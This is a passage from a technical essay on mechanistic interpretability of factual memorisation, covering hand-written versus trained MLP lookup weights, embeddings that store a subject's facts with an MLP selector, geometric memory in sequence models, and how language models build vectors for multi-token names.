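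The hand-written token weights take only three values. In networks trained on the same number of facts, the weights formed three blurred clusters, and in networks trained to their limit they were even more spread out. The trained networks also seemed to represent labels with active neurons rather than silent ones. The organisers' method is therefore probably not an approximation of what training finds.

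AI agents have since made rapid progress on the challenge. One of the organisers reported that agents had found hand-written weights that perform about as well as trained ones, and sometimes slightly better, though the weights were still unpublished at the time. The agents' next task was to find solutions whose weights and activations also resemble those of trained networks.

The problem becomes easy with one more neuron than there are tokens, which is just outside the rules. The first token switches off every neuron except its own and one that is always on. The second token then sets the activation of the first token's neuron to the number of the label. If this activation is $a$, the readout can give each label $c$ the score $ca - c^2/2$, which is highest when $c$ is closest to $a$. For an activation of 7, label 7 scores 24.5 and labels 6 and 8 score 24. With 1,000 tokens and 1,001 neurons,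 this stores a million facts perfectly, each in a single weight that a researcher can find by its row and column. The organisers think this construction gets close to the theoretical limit on capacity, but doubt that training would ever find it.

### What a recipe explains

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* that because they can construct these layers, "we can exactly understand how facts live in them". This is fair for the layers they build, which use a simple retrieval mechanism even when the table is random. They compare the query with every stored key and add up the values, weighted by similarity. So the argument's conclusion that no meaningful account of the lookup exists does not hold for every network that stores an arbitrary table.

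Unlike a usual circuit, however, this mechanism has no single neuron that computes the similarity between the query and a key. Each neuron multiplies two random sums that mean nothing on their own, and the similarity appears only when thousands of these products are added together. This is close to DeepMind's idea that a memorising network might work by combining many weak votes. A researcher who studied the neurons one by one would correctly find no meaningful steps in them, but would be wrong to conclude that the layer computes nothing meaningful.

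A recipe also needs more than brevity to count as an explanation. "Run gradient descent on this table" is a short recipe, but the challenge bans it because it explains very little about how the weights work. The boundary is hard to draw, since ridge regression is allowed even though gradient descent on the same objective would arrive at the same weights. The Hebbian recipe explains more because it lets us predict how a layer will behave before we build it. In Garcia and colleagues' experiments with random vectors, the predicted margins matched the measured ones with an $R^2$ of at least 0.97.

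The remaining gap in capacity could mean that trained networks use a better general method that researchers have not yet identified. It could also mean that training fits the weights to the chance details of a particular table. Crosstalk between random facts is itself random, so an optimiser can search for weights that cancel the most harmful parts of it. Even if the basic method were simple, these adjustments could not be described more briefly than by listing them. The published constructions give some support to this second explanation, since they became more efficient when their designers fitted the weights more closely to the given keys and values. The agents' solutions could help to decide between the two explanations, depending on whether they use a general rule or a long search for each table.

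A network can sometimes store more facts than it learns in training. In one version of the challenge's network, training never got beyond 504 facts. But when someone copied in weights from a similar network that had learned 672 facts, the first network got all 672 right. A hand-written solution could therefore match or beat training without showing what training does. Hebbian sums, solved equations, silent neurons and selector neurons can each reproduce a random table in a different way.

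To identify which method a trained network uses, researchers would have to test predictions that differ between these recipes, such as which facts interfere with each other or which weights change when one fact does. They would also need a way to find the facts, because they have only the model's weights and not the list of keys that someone building a layer starts with. Garcia and colleagues list extracting knowledge from the MLPs of pretrained models among the problems their theory has yet to solve.

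## When a model arranges facts in the geometry of its embeddings

Ravfogel and colleagues found that in small transformers that store random facts, each subject's embedding already contains the facts about that subject, and the MLP only selects the one needed to answer the question. This is the strongest evidence that a network can learn arbitrary facts and still have a mechanism that people understand.

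### Facts in the embedding, selection in the MLP

The task has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. Each relation randomly matches the subjects one-to-one with $N$ attributes, and all relations share the same attributes. For example, the subjects could be people, the attributes cities, and the relations "grew up in", "studied in" and "works in". The network receives a subject and a relation and has to give the attribute. The table is arbitrary, except that no two subjects share an attribute within the same relation.

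Theorists often treat a subject's embedding as a fixed, arbitrary label and store the facts in other weights, as Nichani, Lee and Bietti did in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2025) and Huang, Nichani and colleagues in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026). Ravfogel and colleagues instead put the facts into the embeddings. They give every attribute a code of $6\log_2 N$ entries, each 1 or −1, and prove that codes of this length can differ enough for a readout to tell them apart. A subject's embedding lists the codes of its $R$ attributes in a fixed order, followed by one spare entry, so its length is

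$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1.$$

We can also describe this embedding as a sum of $R$ attribute vectors, each zero outside its own block. With 4,096 subjects and three relations, an embedding has 217 entries, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 18 more.

Suppose Anna grew up in Paris, studied in Lima and works in Oslo, and that each city has a code of three entries. To ask where Anna studied, we give the network "Anna" and the second relation. The relation's embedding is zero except for the number 2 in the spare entry, and attention adds it to Anna's embedding. For each block $\ell$, the MLP then computes a penalty $p_\ell = 2|\ell - 2|$ and replaces every entry $v$ in the block with

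$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v - p_\ell) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-v - p_\ell).$$

| Block | City | Code in Anna's embedding | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (grew up) | Paris | (1, 1, −1) | 2 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 (studied) | Lima | (−1, 1, 1) | 0 | (−1, 1, 1) |
| 3 (works) | Oslo | (1, −1, 1) | 2 | (0, 0, 0) |

With no penalty, the expression returns $v$ unchanged. With a penalty of 2 or more, both ReLUs receive negative numbers and return zero. The MLP adds the three blocks and outputs the code for Lima. Nothing in the MLP refers to Anna or Lima, so it works for any other person too.

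### What training finds

Gradient descent might not find this construction, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. Embeddings with 128 entries were enough to learn all 65,536 facts perfectly, although the construction would need 1,153. When they fixed the embeddings at their random starting values and trained everything else, the network needed 512 entries. In a test with eight relations and 128 to 32,768 subjects, the required embedding length grew logarithmically with the number of subjects when the embeddings were trained. When the embeddings were fixed and the MLP's width stayed the same, the required length grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects.

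To look for the attributes in the learned embeddings, the team fitted a linear map for each relation from some subjects' embeddings to their attributes, then tested it on the other subjects. The maps were almost always right when the network had enough capacity. The network had already memorised the facts about every subject, so the maps were not predicting unknown facts. Their success means that the network stores a given relation in the same way for every subject. With fixed random embeddings, the maps did no better than chance.

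To test whether the networks rely on these attributes, the team used the maps to find the smallest change to a subject's vector that would replace one attribute, such as changing Anna's place of study from Lima to Paris. The networks tended to give the new answer for that relation and keep their old answers for the others. The scores somewhat overstate how well this worked, because the team had to discard the noisiest directions of each map and reported results at the best cut-off for each network.

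The most informative test changed all the facts at once. Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained network, drew new random pairings, and, without further training, used the linear maps to calculate an embedding for each subject that would encode its new attributes. If the MLP had stored the original table, it should have answered questions about the new one at chance level. Instead, the network achieved what the team calls "substantial accuracy". We would not expect perfect accuracy, because the calculation has to fit up to 16 attribute vectors into an embedding no longer than one of them, so it can usually only approximate the new attributes. When the team repeated the test on networks trained with fixed random embeddings, accuracy was near chance.

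The networks' mistakes also fit this account. With 16 relations and only 48 entries per embedding, a network got 59% of the facts right. In 84% of its errors, it gave the subject's attribute for a different relation, as if it had answered that Anna studied in Oslo. The share would be 0.37% if errors were random, and it was 39% for a network with fixed embeddings and similar accuracy. Facts about the same subject therefore interfere with each other far more than facts about different subjects do, as we would expect if all the facts about a subject share an embedding.

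### Where the arbitrary bits went

The facts still take up as much space as before. A random one-to-one pairing of 4,096 subjects and attributes contains about 43,000 bits, so 16 such pairings contain about 692,000. In the network with 128 entries per embedding, the MLP has 131,072 weights. At the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the MLP could hold well under half of the table. The subjects' embeddings have 524,288 entries, which is enough for all of it.

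Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their construction has about as many parameters in total as earlier ones. They also prove a lower bound for networks that answer chained questions, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", in a single pass. If the network uses the same embeddings for input and output, then

$$W + (N + R)\,D \ge (R-1)\,N\log_2\frac{N}{e},$$

where $W$ is the number of bits in the attention and MLP weights and $D$ the number in each embedding. The left side is the size of the whole network, and the right side is roughly the information in all but one of the relations. A designer can take bits out of the MLP only by adding them to the embeddings.

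The selector can't answer a chained question, such as who the mother of x's wife is, from x's embedding alone. That embedding contains x's wife, but her mother is in the wife's embedding. A designer could add the answers to all chained questions to every embedding, but with 16 relations and chains of four steps, each embedding would need to hold 65,536 answers. In experiments with 2,048 subjects, networks that had to answer immediately did much worse as the chains got longer and the number of relations grew. Networks that wrote out each intermediate person were almost always right, even with 16 relations and four steps. Once a network has written a name, it can fetch that person's embedding from the table.

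A full explanation of such a network is therefore a long table and a short rule for using it. The table is as incompressible as the first two premises of the argument imply. But the third premise, that an arbitrary table supplies no meaningful intermediate steps, does not make these networks unreadable. As DeepMind argued, a feature such as "plays basketball" can appear only after the lookup, but here the lookup simply fetches a numbered row from a table, and every step after it has a meaning. The fourth premise is also somewhat weaker here, because the facts about a subject share one row, from which a linear map can read them, instead of being spread over weights that serve every subject.

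The selector exists because each subject has several facts. If the table contained only birthplaces, each embedding could contain a city, and the MLP would have nothing to select. So the short mechanism describes how the facts are organised by subject and relation, but it doesn't explain why Anna studied in Lima.

### Geometry without an obvious reason

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, studied whether training tends to produce structured embeddings rather than a plain lookup (an associative memory with arbitrary embeddings). A plain lookup scores a possible association between $u$ and $v$ as $\Phi(u)^{\top}W\,\Phi(v)$, where $\Phi$ gives the embeddings and $W$ is a single matrix. In geometric memory, the score is $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$, so the embeddings themselves have to reflect how items are related.

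Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained networks to memorise graphs one connection at a time. In one type of graph, many separate paths of equal length start from the same central node. The network learned which nodes are neighbours. For 75% of the paths, it also learned to name the first node after the centre when given the last node. It was then tested on the other paths. A plain lookup would have to follow up to ten connections in a row, without any training on the steps in between. Transformers still did far better than chance on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, and sometimes got every test path right. When the researchers fixed the embeddings at random values, the network failed even after 50,000 passes through the data.

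The learned embeddings explain the difference. The first and last nodes of a path had more similar embeddings than nodes on different paths, so the network could find the answer with one comparison instead of ten lookups. The embeddings formed the same clusters when the team trained a network only on pairs of neighbours, so the path questions had not caused the clustering.

The team ruled out several other explanations for the geometry. Lack of room for a lookup can't be the reason, since the same architectures memorised every connection in small graphs with fixed random embeddings. The geometry isn't easier to learn either. On one small graph, it took about 100 training steps to form, while a plain lookup took two. It also appeared without weight decay or dropout, two common techniques that discourage memorisation.

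The geometry isn't a compressed version of the data either. For a ring of 1,000 nodes, listing each node's next neighbour takes $1{,}000\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10{,}000$ bits, and listing both neighbours takes 20,000. Placing the nodes on a circle takes two coordinates per node, or about 18,000 bits if each coordinate has 500 possible values. Networks can learn the geometry even from connections in one direction, for which the list is shorter than the coordinates.

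Noroozizadeh and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on a simpler network, which has embeddings but no separate matrix for a lookup. During training, its embeddings settle along a few directions that describe the broad shape of the graph, even when each embedding has more entries than the graph has nodes. But this network has no real alternative to a geometry, so its behavior doesn't explain why deeper networks tend to learn a geometry instead of a lookup. Which one a network learns also depends on the training settings. With larger random starting values and a low learning rate, a network learned a ring by plain lookup, and raising the learning rate brought the geometry back.

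These results contradict the common assumption that a network uses plain lookup whenever its facts have no pattern. No connection in the graphs follows from the others, but together the connections determine which nodes lie on the same path, and the embeddings represent this. Unconnected facts, such as a list of birthplaces, imply much less together, so the results are less relevant to them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider the associative view sufficient for such facts.

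### Names of several tokens

Both studies used artificial data in which every subject is a single token with its own embedding. Ravfogel and colleagues ran only preliminary tests on real language models, using five with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fitted linear probes to predict a person's attributes, such as occupation or native language, from the vector for their name. At the best layer, the probes' top prediction was correct for 58 to 66% of people not in their training data. The probes were less accurate on the input embeddings, so later layers must add much of the information.

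However, some of these attributes are easy to guess from a name. On a second set of facts, all of which the models knew, the probes were right about 85% of the time for the languages a person speaks but only 30 to 35% for place of birth in two Llama models. Place of birth has more possible values, which makes it harder for any probe, but it is closer to the arbitrary facts that the argument is about. The team did not repeat the interventions or the freeze test on these models, so we do not know whether their later layers work as selectors.

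The way a model splits names into tokens also matters. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small transformer on ordinary sentences about people, companies, films and other subjects. When each word was a token, linear maps could read 71% of the attributes from the subjects' embeddings. In a similar experiment where each full name was a single token, the maps could read over 97%.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, found that 87% of the names in a collection of news text had two or more tokens. They also tried to reconstruct each name from the vector at its last token. The best models succeeded for about 65% of names, or 93% when they also had access to the text. The vector where researchers usually look for facts about an entity therefore often doesn't fully contain even its name.

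A language model's embedding table has no row for the player "Michael Jordan", so the early layers have to compute a vector for him, which DeepMind calls a multi-token embedding. If that vector contains the player's facts, these layers must map his name to arbitrary facts without a row to look up, whereas the small transformers store that mapping in their embedding tables.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) studies a similar step in twelve language models. Busigin and Pinter split words that normally have a single token, such as "poor", into fragments, such as "po" and "or". In Llama 2 7B, attention in the second layer passes a signal from the first fragment to the last, and the MLP combines it with the last fragment's own embedding. Swapping in the attention output from another word with the same ending moved the final vector about halfway towards that word. For words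 with the same beginning, swapping the MLP output had a similar effect. Attention and the MLP had the same roles in the other models, though some needed more layers. These experiments identify which components assemble a word, but not how the MLP's weights turn a particular pair of fragments into the right vector. They also had to leave out names that always have several tokens, since these have no single-token version for comparison.

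For real language models, then, the evidence weakens the third premise only for the steps after the model has turned a name into a vector. The later layers could be readable even if the early ones contain an arbitrary table in a form that nobody can explain. Researchers could test this by repeating the freeze test in the middle of a pretrained model. They would replace the vector for a name with one calculated to encode invented facts, then check whether the later layers answer questions about all of those facts with the invented answers.
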